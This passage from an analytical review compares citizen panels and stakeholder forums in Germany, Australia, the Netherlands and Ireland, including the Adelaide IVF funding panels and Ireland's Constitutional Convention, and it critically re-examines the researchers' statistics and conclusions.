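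Landwehr and Holzinger illustrated the theory by analysing a German parliamentary debate and a citizens' conference, both on the import of embryonic stem cells. The subject was the same in both, unlike in the Dresden and farming forums. But the researchers deliberately chose settings at opposite extremes, so the format differed as well as the members. Even if opinions changed much more in one setting than in the other, the comparison could not show whether party loyalty or the parliamentary format had caused the difference.

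The same difficulty affects the German contrast more generally. The evidence in *Turning up the Heat* is interpretive, with no random assignment to separate the causes. A Dresden citizen could reject embryo testing without losing anything, unless she needed it herself, while an organic farmer who gave way on crop separation could lose her certification. The farming delegates also argued in front of the ministry that would later lead work on the new law, so they had a reason to hold back concessions. The later biobank comparison by Niemeyer and colleagues supports the contrast between citizens and stakeholders, though its findings on policy influence suggest that such stakes matter too.

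Lasting disagreement does not prove that mandates caused it, either. In Berlin, a working group at the Max Delbrück Center, a biomedical research institute, wrote to 14,000 people about a citizens' conference on stem cell research. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk reports that about 500 replied and that the organizers drew twelve of them by lot. After three weekends, the twelve more or less agreed only in opposing the creation of embryos specifically for research. They still disagreed about much of the rest, even though they had no organizations to answer to.

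The finding about partisan forums is better supported than the explanation for it. Hendriks and colleagues claim only that such forums *can* have trouble with legitimacy and impact, which one clear case is enough to establish. Showing that citizens generally deliberate better, or that accountability is the reason, would require many comparable forums.

### When interest groups refuse to take part

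Citizen panels need interest groups even when those groups have no seats on them, because the groups supply much of the evidence and challenge one another's claims in front of people who have not yet taken sides. A citizens' jury in New South Wales, Australia, lost both benefits. In February 2001, eleven randomly selected citizens met for three days to consider whether buyers should pay a refundable deposit on drink containers. Environmental groups and local governments supported the idea, while the drinks and packaging industries opposed it. Hendriks, who managed the social research for the official review that ran the jury, describes what happened.

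The organizers held four meetings with the interest groups, and early goodwill turned into hostility. Groups on both sides asked why people with no knowledge of the issue should be involved. They wanted more time for their own presentations and less control for the jurors. The industry groups said their market surveys already showed what the public thought, and lobbied the state premier and the environment minister. They withdrew a week before the jury met.

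The industry's withdrawal also kept its opponents from presenting to the jury, because the organizers feared that the jury would look biased if it heard only one side. Officials and academics explained the various positions instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they could not question the groups themselves.

The companies had also misjudged the jurors. They expected citizens to see them as the "evil" private sector, but many of the jurors were in business themselves, and the jury took commercial concerns into account in its recommendations. Hendriks was an organizer and so hardly neutral, but she concedes a weakness in the design. It put experts in public participation on one committee and the interest groups on another, so the groups felt shut out of decisions about the process. An independent evaluator judged the process a success, but Hendriks (2011) later titled her chapter on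 the case in *The Politics of Public Deliberation* "Deliberation Wasted".

Businesses had more reason to leave than environmental groups did. A group that can win support by arguing in public benefits from an audience of citizens, but a company with private access to ministers may gain nothing and risk embarrassment. In *When the Forum Meets Interest Politics*, Hendriks (2006) compared four cases and found that groups' responses ranged from cooperation to deliberate disruption. Groups were most likely to support a citizen panel when the political situation gave them a strategic reason to go public. Campaigners can be hostile too. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, an advocacy network, mocked exercises like the Berlin conference as "discursive playgrounds".

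Hendriks still sees a role for interest groups. In her book she calls for "strategic deliberators", advocates who follow the rules of deliberation for the time being because it serves their aims. In her 2002 article she suggests giving groups a larger part in designing the process, involving their ordinary members as well as their leaders, and asking them to respond once the citizens have reported. She also points to a sequence that the sociologist Ortwin Renn devised. Stakeholders first name the values and criteria that matter, experts then assess how each option performs against them, and randomly selected citizens evaluate the options. An industry could still walk out before the last stage, but the citizens would already have its criteria.

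## Australia: patients, clinicians and randomly sampled citizens on funding fertility treatment

A project in Adelaide, South Australia, put the same question to three separate panels, whereas the two German forums dealt with different topics. One panel consisted of former fertility patients, one of clinicians, and one of citizens who had never had fertility treatment. *Disinvestment policy and the public funding of assisted reproductive technologies* (Hodgetts, Hiller and colleagues, 2014) compares their answers.

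Australia's public insurance scheme, Medicare, subsidized in vitro fertilization (IVF) and similar treatments, with no limit on a patient's age or number of cycles (attempts). Private clinics provided most of the treatment. Patients paid the rest of the fee until their spending for the year passed a threshold, after which the government paid that part too. The cost to taxpayers had climbed steeply, and successive governments had considered restricting access. The researchers asked each panel whether the criteria for public funding should change, and why.

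Disinvestment means withdrawing money from a treatment already in use, and officials expect it to provoke opposition. *Challenges in Australian policy processes for disinvestment* lists resistance rooted in clinicians' training and established practice among the obstacles. The Adelaide researchers wanted to know whether people with a stake would accept limits after seeing and discussing the evidence.

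### How the panels worked

Each panel met in two rounds some weeks apart. Before the second discussion, the researchers told each panel what the other two had concluded. *The ASTUTE Health study protocol* (Watt, Hiller and colleagues, 2012) gives the details.

| | Former patients | Citizens | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Newspaper advertisement | Random sample, balanced by sex, age and income | Nominations from medical bodies, direct invitations and referrals |
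| Members in round one | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Members in round two | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Time | Two evenings of about four hours | Two days | Two sessions of about four hours |
| Advance information | Topic and context only | Written briefing a week ahead | Brief summary |

The citizens' panel was randomly sampled but not fully typical of the public. Six of its 14 members had already sat on another citizens' jury, far more than would be expected by chance, so the recruitment company's pool probably included people who had taken part in earlier research. Only one member was between 31 and 40.

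Watt and colleagues kept the panels apart "to avoid capture by vested interests", to balance power and to cater for different levels of expertise. Hodgetts and colleagues, citing *Turning up the Heat*, add that separate panels let people voice partisan opinions freely. One patient said of fertility doctors that "they're benefiting from you being a repeat client", which she might not have said in front of her own doctor.

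The three panels drew on the same evidence but were given very different amounts of it. A systematic review had found that treatment works less well as women get older, with a marked drop after 42, and slightly less well with each further cycle. The citizens heard about this on their first day, along with presentations on costs and ethics. The patients spent their first evening mostly on other countries' funding rules and past Australian proposals. They saw a short presentation on age only in the second round, when they also learned what the other panels had proposed. An upper age limit of 45 appears in all three panels' conclusions, but these were not independent judgments because the panels had heard one another's ideas.

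### What the panels decided

| | Former patients | Citizens | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits for a subsidy | 21 to 45 | 18 to 45 | Most opposed a blanket limit; one wanted 45 |
| Funded cycles | No limit | Five per child, for up to two children; only two after age 40 | No limit |
| Weight and smoking | Help with both as part of treatment | No subsidy for current smokers or people with obesity, with a right of appeal over weight | Sharply divided; no exclusion |
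| Patient payments | A share of every cycle, according to income | Two free cycles, then a share of each | A share, with a free cycle for people who cannot afford it |

Under the patients' plan, a 41-year-old woman who smokes, has no children and earns little could have as many subsidized cycles as she wanted, pay according to her income and get help to stop smoking. The citizens would give her no subsidized treatment until she stopped smoking, then give her two free cycles. The clinicians would leave the decision about treatment to her doctor and charge her a share of the cost after one free cycle.

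The published account is inconsistent in two places. Hodgetts and colleagues list 45 as the clinicians' age limit in their summary, but they describe a discussion in which one clinician argued for that limit and the panel generally rejected blanket limits. They also write that no panel reached consensus on weight and smoking, but report that the citizens agreed on restrictions.

All three panels preferred to judge patients individually. The patients and clinicians thought a test of ovarian reserve, which estimates a woman's remaining supply of eggs, would be a fairer basis for limits than her age. The panels disagreed more about what infertility is. The clinicians and most of the citizens wanted the government to fund its treatment like that of any other medical condition, but the patients were split. Some called treatment a want rather than a need, because nobody dies without it, while others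 replied that they had not chosen to be infertile.

### Did the stakeholders set their interests aside?

Hodgetts and colleagues conclude that "reductionist, deterministic" accounts of stakeholder self-interest proved unfounded, since each panel put equity and responsibility ahead of its own concerns. That is fair for the crudest such account, in which anyone with a stake rejects every limit, but the evidence doesn't show that interests had no influence.

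The patients provide the best support for the conclusion. They agreed that public money is limited and that a poor chance of success can justify refusing a subsidy. One said she wouldn't expect the government to pay for three cycles when her own chances were so small. At their first meeting they discussed an age limit of 42, about the age at which at least three of them had been treated. People who thought only of themselves would hardly have considered it. But they settled on 45, which would still have let those three qualify.

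By then the patients had little to lose from limits on subsidies. The researchers excluded anyone who was having treatment, planned to have it soon or had finished less than three years earlier. The three-year rule alone removed 12 of the 32 people who came forward. Because failed treatment can cause lasting distress, the researchers also admitted only patients whose treatment had succeeded. *Hope and Exploitation in Commercial Provision of Assisted Reproductive Technologies* puts the average chance of a live birth at around 24 percent per cycle. If that chance applied to every attempt, 44 of every 100 patients would still have no baby from treatment after three cycles. Those 44 would have the most reason to object to limits, and none of them could have joined the panel. Someone who already knows that her own treatment worked can also easily accept a rule that reserves subsidies for people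 with good prospects.

Panel findings on whether patients should pay part of the cost of treatment could depend on which patients are chosen. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a German survey by Rauprich in which one-third of patients, two-thirds of fertility doctors and three-quarters of other respondents accepted such payments, roughly the order one would expect from self-interest. In Adelaide, every panel accepted them. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that Australians are used to such payments throughout the health system. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the patients in Adelaide had stopped paying for treatment.

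None of the patients represented an organization, so none risked a conflict with a board or with the companies that fund some patient groups. A concession would not deny anyone treatment either, because the exercise was hypothetical and the project was independent of government, although the researchers planned to present the conclusions to policy advisers.

The clinicians' answers closely matched their interests. Some IVF clinics are listed on stock exchanges, and private equity firms invest in the industry. Most of the panel opposed a blanket limit on subsidies, which would leave clinics with fewer customers and doctors with less discretion. One clinician called for "a big increase in funding", arguing that fertility treatment produces more healthy years of life for the money than many parts of medicine. Even the member who wanted Medicare to stop paying at 45 said that older women could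 pay for treatment themselves.

The same answers also fit a doctor's ethics. Someone who treats individuals all day has good reason to distrust a rule based on averages, and three of the eight clinicians worked outside reproductive medicine, in fields such as newborn care. Either motive would lead clinicians to support the same policy, so we cannot tell from the discussion which was at work. Asking them about a cap on clinics' fees would have separated the two motives, because a cap would make treatment more affordable, much as a free cycle does, but the clinics would bear the cost instead of the taxpayer.

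It is also hard to tell which panel was most open to persuasion, because the researchers did not measure opinions before the first session. Their account does show the citizens changing their views. A majority first backed a maximum of ten cycles and later changed this to five per child. On payments, the citizens began with a charge for every cycle, considered a cap on each patient's spending, and ended with nine out of ten in favour of two free cycles. In their preliminary analysis, Watt and colleagues also found such revisions particularly evident among citizens. However, the citizens had two days to revise their views, while the patients had two evenings. Four citizens, two patients and two clinicians also missed the second round. If any of them stayed away because they disliked the direction of the discussion, the final positions overstate how far each panel agreed.

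### Restrictions that fall on other people

The citizens, who had no personal stake in treatment, drew up the longest list of exclusions. Besides smokers and people with obesity, they wanted to bar convicted paedophiles and child abusers and, subject to appeal, users of illegal drugs. The patients also ruled out current drug users and convicted child abusers. One citizen doubted that treatment was worth the money when nobody could guarantee that the resulting child would work and pay taxes, while another was appalled that anyone would put a price on a life.

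The citizens' impartiality may have had a drawback. The organizers had excluded everyone who had undergone fertility treatment or planned to, so the citizens were writing rules that would probably never apply to them. The patients started from a similar position on weight and smoking, and many accepted that a patient should do her part. Then some objected that people do not always choose their weight, and asked whether hospitals would next refuse to operate on anyone overweight. The patients' panel recommended help with both problems instead of exclusion. A citizen raised much the same objection, noting that the public pays for heart disease in people who smoke and don't exercise, but she remained in the minority.

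As well as expressing disapproval, the citizens argued that smoking and obesity reduce the chance of success and can harm the child. One clinician argued the same and put a smoker's chance of a successful cycle at half a non-smoker's. The citizens were the most generous of the three panels on payments. The agenda for their sessions may also have encouraged restrictions. On the first day they had 90 minutes to list every criterion that could limit funding, refine the list and vote on which ones should count. The protocol sets out no such exercise for the patients, whose sessions started from their own experience. The researchers had also shown all three panels New Zealand's rules, which took weight and smoking into account.

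Some citizens may have held these views before their discussion. *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* reports a study of 60 randomly chosen patients from two general practices in North Yorkshire, England, who completed questionnaires before and after two group discussions. At the start, about half wanted smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs to have lower priority for health care. By the end, participants had become more hesitant about how much their own views should count in setting priorities. Similar questionnaires before and after the Adelaide discussion would have shown whether it strengthened the citizens' wish to exclude smokers.

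The citizens also trusted doctors more than the patients did. They agreed with the clinicians that doctors' judgment should matter most in deciding whether treatment was likely to work. The patients wanted guidelines requiring doctors to be open about costs and likely outcomes. They had seen in their own consultations that the doctors recommending another cycle were also selling it. This fits the suggestion by Kahane and colleagues that people with a stake may be better than citizens at noticing when someone else's interests are shaping the advice.

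### The project's second case

The Adelaide project also examined blood tests for vitamin B12 and folate. Combined use of the two tests grew by more than 20 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, although the accuracy of B12 testing varies widely. The researchers consulted general practitioners, specialists, pathology providers and citizens, but could not identify a suitable group of patients because testing is so common.

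*Citizens' perspectives on disinvestment from publicly funded pathology tests* (Street, Callaghan and colleagues, 2015) reports that, over a weekend in 2011, the ten citizens who stayed to the end settled on seven criteria for funding a test, such as its accuracy, the severity of the disease and the cost to the community of not testing. The paper compares these with a list that experts had published two years earlier, not with the conclusions of the clinicians' panels, so the comparison is looser than in the fertility case. The two lists overlapped a good deal. The citizens considered social and emotional harms that the experts had left out, including the distress of a false alarm. Unlike the experts, they did not consider whether withdrawing a test would leave some groups of patients with less access to care.

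The citizens' silence on equity may have been due to their briefing. Street and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had presented the relevant ethical arguments to the citizens. The fertility panel, which heard from an ethicist, argued about equity at length and proposed free cycles partly to achieve it. The topics and participants differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but when a briefing leaves out a value, citizens' silence about it is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

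The citizens disagreed about personal responsibility here too. Some suggested a smaller subsidy for people whose diet might explain a B12 deficiency, such as vegans, and others called that discrimination. They all agreed that the public should pay to test a vegan's child, who had not chosen the diet.

### Dutch panels with a budget to cut

Few other researchers have put the same question to separate panels of stakeholders and citizens. Such studies can look more common than they are because researchers sometimes call ordinary residents stakeholders. For *Community recommendations on biobank governance*, researchers in California defined the state's residents as stakeholders and recruited 51 of them by stratified random sampling, so these were citizen panels. Niemeyer and colleagues analysed two Western Australian biobank forums, one of stakeholders and one of citizens, but the reported scores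 do not cover what the members recommended.

The closest parallel to Adelaide is an older Dutch experiment, which Stronks, Strijbis and colleagues (1997) describe in *Who should decide?* Six panels of about nine people each acted as a parliamentary committee. They all received the same files and had five hours to cut nearly a third from the budget for ten health services, including IVF. One panel consisted of active officers of national patients' associations. Two represented the public, one made up mostly of university students and the other of civil servants who did not work on health. The other three were one each of trainee general practitioners, hospital specialists and employees of a health insurer.

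The officers, who all had a chronic illness, defended long-term home care and travel allowances and cut prevention and short-term care. Stronks and colleagues found that the patients and the insurers openly used self-interest to set priorities. The public panels stressed individual responsibility, proposed that people pay part of the cost of treating sports injuries, and wholly or partly excluded IVF. The specialists regarded infertility as a disease and kept IVF in the budget. The general practitioners would fund it only for women with no children or one child. Of all the panels, the doctors paid the most attention to equal access.

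In the Dutch panels, much as later in Adelaide, the public was readier than the doctors to hold people responsible for their health, and most doctors were reluctant to exclude anyone. Neither pattern is well established. The Dutch organizers had people with contacts in each group pick the members, so the public panels were young and highly educated. *What Drives Health-Care Spending Priorities?* (Salkeld, Henry and colleagues, 2007) cites a study by Wiseman that found considerable agreement between the priorities of health professionals and the public.

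The patients behaved quite differently in the two countries, and there are at least three possible reasons. Unlike the Australians, the Dutch officers answered to associations. The Dutch officers were also still ill, so they might need the services they defended. Finally, they had a fixed sum to save, so protecting one service meant cutting another, whereas the Adelaide panels could endorse limits in principle without finding specific savings. A fourth Adelaide panel, made up of officers of an infertility association and given the same task, would have helped to show how much answering to an association mattered.

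## Ireland: 66 citizens and 33 politicians in one Constitutional Convention

Whereas the Adelaide researchers kept their panels apart to prevent capture, the Irish government's Convention on the Constitution seated 66 citizens and 33 politicians together under an independent chairman. It met from December 2012 to February 2014. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, call it the first national deliberative forum to mix citizens and politicians. They examine whether the politicians dominated the discussion, brought an ideological bias or distorted the results.

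Events in Canada gave a reason to include politicians. British Columbia and Ontario had each asked a citizens' assembly without politicians to recommend an electoral system. The major parties stayed silent in the referendum campaigns that followed, and both proposals failed. British Columbia's proposal won 58 percent of the vote but needed 60 (Courant, 2021, *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*). Parties with members in an assembly might find its results harder to ignore. Critics feared that the politicians would take over. One newspaper columnist described the planned Convention as one part parliamentary committee and "two parts focus group".

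### How the Convention worked

A polling company drew the citizens from the electoral register and balanced them by sex, age, region, social class and occupation. Parties received seats in proportion to their strength in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, and filled them as they liked. Fine Gael, the larger party in government, asked for volunteers, and its whip chose among them. Labour, its coalition partner, held a vote. Four seats went to parties from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Members who could not attend could send substitutes, and politicians did so more often than citizens. In all, 52 members of the Oireachtas shared its 29 seats.

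The government set eight topics, including same-sex marriage, blasphemy, the voting age and the electoral system. The members chose the last two, parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights. Each topic got one weekend, except the electoral system, which got two. According to a note of March 2017 published by the Citizens' Assembly (2023), members spent Saturday listening to experts and advocacy groups and talking at their tables. That night the Convention's academic and legal advisers drafted a ballot paper. Members discussed the wording on Sunday morning, with little time for revisions, and voted before lunch.

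Each table had seven or eight members, with citizens and politicians mixed, and the seating changed from one meeting to the next. A trained facilitator tried to give everyone an equal chance to speak, and a note-taker recorded the discussion. The public could watch the plenary sessions online, but the table discussions were private and the ballots secret. A politician could therefore concede a point at her table and vote against her party without her party finding out. Delegates in Germany's farming dialogue could not do this as safely. The Convention thus tested politicians who were partly free of their mandates. The secrecy also limits the evidence, because the official results do not separate the citizens' votes from the politicians'.

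Three of the four researchers had a stake in the Convention. Farrell led its advisory team, Suiter and Harris belonged to that team, and Farrell and Suiter gave presentations on electoral reform to the Convention's members. Courant observes that most research on the Irish assemblies comes from a small group of academics who helped to organize and promote them. But the four researchers published some unflattering conclusions about the Convention, and their tables are detailed enough for a reader to check most of those conclusions.

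### Did the politicians dominate?

At the end of each weekend, members indicated on a questionnaire whether they agreed that "some participants tended to dominate the discussion". Citizens agreed in 14 percent of their 310 responses and politicians in 9 percent of their 93, a difference that was not statistically significant. Large majorities of both groups disagreed. Agreement was highest for the weekends on subjects that politicians knew best, at 15 and 16 percent for the two on the electoral system and 20 percent for the one on parliamentary reform.

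These figures count responses rather than people, since the same members answered after several weekends. Between 57 and 75 percent of members replied each time, and those who felt ignored may have been less likely to reply again. The question also didn't cover who was dominating, so the answers can't show whether it was citizens or politicians.

Note-takers also put a tick beside a member's name for each contribution at the tables. They recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians. Farrell and colleagues write that, on a per capita basis, citizens spoke 61 percent of the time and politicians 39 percent. But 560 is 61 percent of the total of 916, so these are the raw shares, with no adjustment for there being twice as many citizens. Dividing by the number of seats gives

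$$\frac{560}{66} \approx 8.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{356}{33} \approx 10.8.$$

Politicians spoke about 27 percent more often per seat than citizens did. If their seats were empty more often than the citizens' were, the difference per person present was larger.

The count is rough, because a tick could stand for a word of agreement or a long speech. The total also seems far too small. 916 contributions from 99 seats over eight weekends is little more than one per person per weekend, even though the programme for the first Saturday on electoral reform allowed up to three hours for table discussions. The note-takers must have missed most of what people said, and nobody knows whether they missed citizens and politicians equally.

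Nine citizens gave interviews near the end of the Convention, and most felt that the politicians had not tried to dominate the tables. One said, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up". Another had opposed including politicians but came to find them helpful. But some interviewees remembered individual politicians who dominated, or "subtle ways" of exerting influence, such as advising the note-taker on how to summarize the discussion. Influencing the summaries would matter more than a little extra speaking time, because they were used to report each table's views to the rest of the Convention. In the plenary sessions, politicians were generally first to the microphone.

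Farrell and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the politicians dominated the citizens, saying they found "no evidence" of it. That is too strong given the difference in speaking rates, but the citizens' own accounts make serious domination at the tables unlikely. An English experiment on a similar question found the opposite. This may be partly because the Irish members had over a year to get used to one another, while the English groups met for only two weekends.

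Politicians with an obvious interest did not always get their way. During the first weekend on electoral reform, Senator David Norris proposed that the Convention ask to discuss the planned abolition of the Senate before the referendum on it. The members rejected this by 57 to 41 percent.

### Which politicians took part

Parties chose their own members, so politicians with an agenda could have sought seats to influence the outcome. To check, Farrell and colleagues used a survey of candidates from the 2011 general election. They combined answers to 19 questions into one score, with higher scores meaning more conservative views. The 13 Convention members who had answered the survey averaged 4.23, and 69 other elected representatives averaged 5.03.

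This gap is much smaller than the differences between parties. Fine Gael candidates averaged 8.17, while candidates from Sinn Féin, a left-wing party, averaged −4.43. Replacing one typical Fine Gael candidate among the 13 with a typical Sinn Féin candidate would lower the average by almost a point, which is more than the whole gap. Farrell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.25, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur a quarter of the time if the two groups did not differ. A standard two-sided test on their published averages, sample sizes and spreads gives about 0.65, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

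They found a larger difference when they compared the politicians who actually attended with those who did not, with a p-value of 0.058, and concluded that they are "94 per cent sure" that attendees were more liberal. This does not follow, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no real difference, so it cannot give the probability that there is one. They did not publish the analysis, so it is unclear whether it counts a regular attender once in total or once for each weekend. Counting the same person repeatedly would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

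Even a real difference would not show a plan to influence the Convention. Liberal politicians may simply enjoy such exercises more, or have fewer weekend commitments. Most of the 19 questions also concerned the economy or the bank bailout, and answers to those are a poor guide to someone's opinion on blasphemy. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless treat the hypothesis as supported and recommend choosing politicians by lottery in future. A lottery would be a sensible precaution, although politicians could still decline to attend.

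### How many members changed their minds

Members also answered questions on the weekend's topic before and after the discussion. Across seven topics, 22 of the 73 responses that began in opposition to change (30 percent) ended in favour of it, and 16 of the 261 that began in favour (6 percent) no longer were. In total, 38 of the 334 responses (about 11 percent) moved into or out of support, but these moves largely offset each other, and support rose only from 78 to 80 percent.

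The counts below follow from the percentages that Farrell and colleagues published for each topic.

| Topic | Responses | In favour before | In favour after | Switched either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 51 | 40 | 45 | 9 |
| Clause on women in the home | 55 | 51 | 55 | 4 |
| Women in politics | 54 | 49 | 50 | 3 |
| Voting age | 55 | 31 | 32 | 5 |
| Votes for citizens abroad | 45 | 36 | 37 | 5 |
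| Blasphemy | 43 | 34 | 31 | 5 |
| Electoral system | 31 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| All topics | 334 | 261 | 267 | 38 |

Opponents look five times as open to persuasion as supporters (30 percent against 6 percent), but inconsistent answers could produce a similar pattern. Suppose four-fifths of members favoured change, nobody changed their mind, and each answer had a 6 percent chance of being a mistake. About 24 percent of the apparent opponents and 7 percent of the apparent supporters would then switch between the two questionnaires. The apparent opponents would switch more often because theirs is the smaller group, so members who answered by mistake would make up a larger share of it. Unlike We the Citizens, the Convention had no comparison group.

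On same-sex marriage, all six politicians who answered the first questionnaire were in favour, so the 11 opponents were all citizens. Seven of them later adopted the politicians' position, but they had also heard legal experts and campaigners on both sides. Support ended up at 88 percent in the questionnaires but was 79 percent in the secret ballot, either because opponents were less likely to return the questionnaire or because some members answered differently when they voted.

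Farrell and colleagues do not report what share of each group changed their minds, which would be the most useful figure for the wider comparison between stakeholders and citizens. They report only that a regression on the weekend surveys, comparing the two groups while allowing for other factors, found no significant difference. The Convention therefore provides no good evidence that citizens changed their minds more or less readily than politicians.

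### Electoral reform, where politicians had a stake

Irish voters elect the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, by the single transferable vote. They rank the candidates in a constituency with three to five seats, and surplus votes for a winner and votes for an eliminated candidate pass to the voters' next choices. Candidates from the same party compete with one another, often by doing favours for constituents. Every sitting deputy had won under this system, so changing it threatened their jobs.

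In Farrell and colleagues' table, the number in favour of electoral reform fell from 20 to 17 out of 31, which is still 55 percent. These figures do not support their conclusion that opinion "shifted from favouring electoral reform to opposing it", towards the position most politicians held. In the Convention's ballot, 54 percent voted to change the electoral system and 45 percent voted against.

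The comparison of starting positions is also weak. Four of the seven politicians who answered opposed reform, while 17 of the 24 citizens who answered supported it. Five supporters later turned against reform, and two opponents came to support it. Only three politicians had been in favour, so at least two of the five who turned against it were citizens, but the published figures do not show whether politicians persuaded them.

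Farrell and colleagues also use a survey that 31 politicians and 49 citizens answered after the Convention had ended. On blasphemy, the baseline topic, politicians were about 16 percentage points more likely than citizens to favour change, but on the electoral system they were about 14 points less likely. The p-value for this 30-point reversal is 0.064. The model tested seven topics against the baseline, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck would be more than a third. The result is still plausible, because politicians have an evident reason to dislike electoral reform. But a difference of opinion at the end does not show that one group influenced the other, and if politicians had won the citizens over completely, the survey would have found no difference.

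The votes themselves provide better evidence. The Convention on the Constitution's *Dáil Electoral System* (2013) gives the results, in percent.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Change the existing system | 54 | 45 |
| Replace it with a mixed-member system | 20 | 79 |
| Give every constituency at least five seats | 86 | 13 |
| Make deputies who become ministers give up their seats | 59 | 40 |
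| Let citizens start legislation or referendums by petition | 83 | 16 |

Assuming politicians cast a third of the votes, they did not decide the rejection of a mixed-member system, in which some deputies win local seats and others come from party lists. Even if every politician voted against it, about 70 percent of the citizens must have done so too. On the same assumption, most politicians cannot have opposed five-seat constituencies, even if politicians cast all the votes against them. A convention controlled by politicians would also have been unlikely to vote to make ministers give up their seats or to let citizens bypass parliament.

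Politicians could still have influenced the result by persuasion, and one deputy later described how. In the debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Fourth Report of the Constitutional Convention on the Dáil Electoral System* (2014), he recalled that some citizens had criticized deputies for spending too much time on local problems. The deputies explained that they would do less of this work if constituents stopped asking for it, and the citizens replied that they wanted deputies to deal with such problems. The deputies were supplying knowledge that few other people had while also defending the system that had elected them. The Convention had several outside experts on electoral systems who could have checked whether deputies elsewhere do less local work.

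A panel of citizens alone might well have kept the single transferable vote too. Another deputy told the Dáil that a 2011 survey of about 6,000 people had found a majority against abandoning it, and that Irish voters had twice rejected single-seat constituencies in referendums. The deputy added that British Columbia's citizens-only assembly had recommended a system like Ireland's. Farrell and colleagues advise against giving mixed panels topics in which politicians have a vested interest. Their evidence of distortion is too weak to justify this advice by itself, but a convenor might follow it to avoid suspicion.

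The citizens also had interests at stake. At the start, half of the citizens and 71 percent of the politicians favoured a lower voting age, and 76 percent of the citizens and all seven politicians favoured votes for citizens living abroad. Farrell and colleagues point out that both reforms would dilute existing voters' votes. Some citizens may simply have thought 16-year-olds were too young. But if self-interest is a fair explanation for politicians' resistance to electoral reform, it may also explain why some voters resist extending the vote to others.

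### Politicians as advocates for the results

Suiter, Farrell and colleagues argue in *People with Politicians* that mixing citizens and politicians helped the Convention succeed politically. Using a survey of politicians who had taken part and others who had not, they report that those who had taken part came to champion its recommendations. The citizens' presence let reluctant parties point out that the proposals had come from the public. This advantage, if real, is important because politicians return to parliament when a panel disbands.

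But politicians who volunteer for a convention, or whose colleagues choose them for it, may have been keener on reform from the start. Comparing them with other politicians cannot separate this difference from the effect of taking part. A survey before the first meeting would have helped to do so. The Dáil debate of December 2014 illustrates the problem. Several deputies who had been members praised the Convention, and one proposed bringing everyone back to review what had become of their work. Another, who advocated larger constituencies before the Convention recommended them, was pleased that it had "endorsed positions that I have long shared".

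Proposals that ministers disliked failed even when they had advocates in parliament. The government rejected five-seat constituencies, which 86 percent of the Convention had supported, saying the existing arrangement had served the country well since 1948. A minister told the Oireachtas (2015) that the government had accepted the report's two main recommendations, to keep the current voting system and to establish an electoral commission. Yet the first electoral recommendation in the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention Reports & Recommendations* is to amend the system by enlarging constituencies and ending the alphabetical order of candidates. The electoral commission was already in the government's programme. One deputy asked what the Convention had been for if the government accepted only what it had already planned to do.

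The government agreed to a referendum on same-sex marriage, and voters approved the change in May 2015. In politicalreform.ie's *The Constitutional Convention should take some of the credit* (2015), the former justice minister Alan Shatter credits the Convention with taking party politics out of the question, so that the campaign could focus on people's lives. The post concedes that nobody can prove there would have been no referendum without the Convention.

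### The Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018

Ireland's next assembly had 99 randomly selected citizens, a chair and no politicians. Farrell and colleagues think the government left politicians out because the assembly's main topic, the constitutional ban on abortion, was too toxic for them. The assembly recommended removing the ban, and voters did so in May 2018. An assembly can therefore succeed politically without politicians as members.

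Politicians became involved later in the Assembly's process. The Convention had sent its reports to parliament for a government response, whereas the Assembly's report on abortion went first to a committee of both houses, which drew its own conclusions before the wider debate. Legislators could examine the proposals and may have come to advocate for them without having sat with the citizens, which avoided the risk of politicians dominating the discussions. Doyle and Walsh, in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, emphasize the support of the legislative majority as a factor in whether recommendations are taken up, and either arrangement could help secure it.

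The two bodies differed in more than their membership. The Assembly spent five weekends on abortion, while the Convention spent one on marriage. The Assembly also met after the marriage referendum had shown that such a process could lead to change. With only one body of each kind to compare, nobody can tell how much the presence or absence of politicians contributed to the outcomes.

### Why Irish politicians set up assemblies

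The Convention's mixed membership came more from coalition bargaining than from theories of deliberation. Saintraint and Suiter explain in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives* that Fine Gael had promised a citizens' assembly on electoral reform, while Labour had promised a convention of politicians, experts and citizens on a new constitution. The two parties settled on a hybrid with a long list of topics. Labour wanted same-sex marriage on the list, and Fine Gael, which was divided on it, could agree to a discussion without agreeing to the policy.

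In 2023 Saintraint and Suiter interviewed 13 Irish politicians and four organizers of assemblies, and found that later governments had used assemblies in much the same way. In 2016 an independent deputy, Katherine Zappone, made her support for a minority government conditional on action to repeal the abortion ban. The Green Party, then in opposition, got climate change added to the Assembly's agenda, which spared Fine Gael a direct conflict between its urban and farming supporters. Some interviewees valued assemblies as a way to work through divisive questions or gauge public opinion, while others said they were a way to avoid responsibility or "kicking the can down the road". Interviewees who described assemblies as protection from angry voters generally attributed the tactic to other parties.

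Interviewees agreed that assemblies have only the authority that elected politicians give them, so a government can cite a recommendation it likes and dismiss one it doesn't. The Convention's record is consistent with this. The government held a referendum on lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, which members had supported by only 50 to 47 percent, but rejected proposals for stronger economic, social and cultural rights, which they had supported by 85 to 15 percent. A government with this much control over the agenda and the response has little need to influence the discussion at the tables. Some interviewees also worried about the influence of an assembly's chair and secretary.

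The abortion referendum encouraged politicians to treat assemblies as a guide to public opinion. Saintraint and Suiter compare a 64 percent vote in the Assembly with the 66.4 percent of voters who supported repeal. Some of that closeness was luck, because random panels vary so much. In 2024 the government held referendums on care and gender equality, again after assemblies on similar subjects. Turnout was much lower, and a large majority rejected the changes.

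## England, Finland and Brussels: citizen groups with and without politicians

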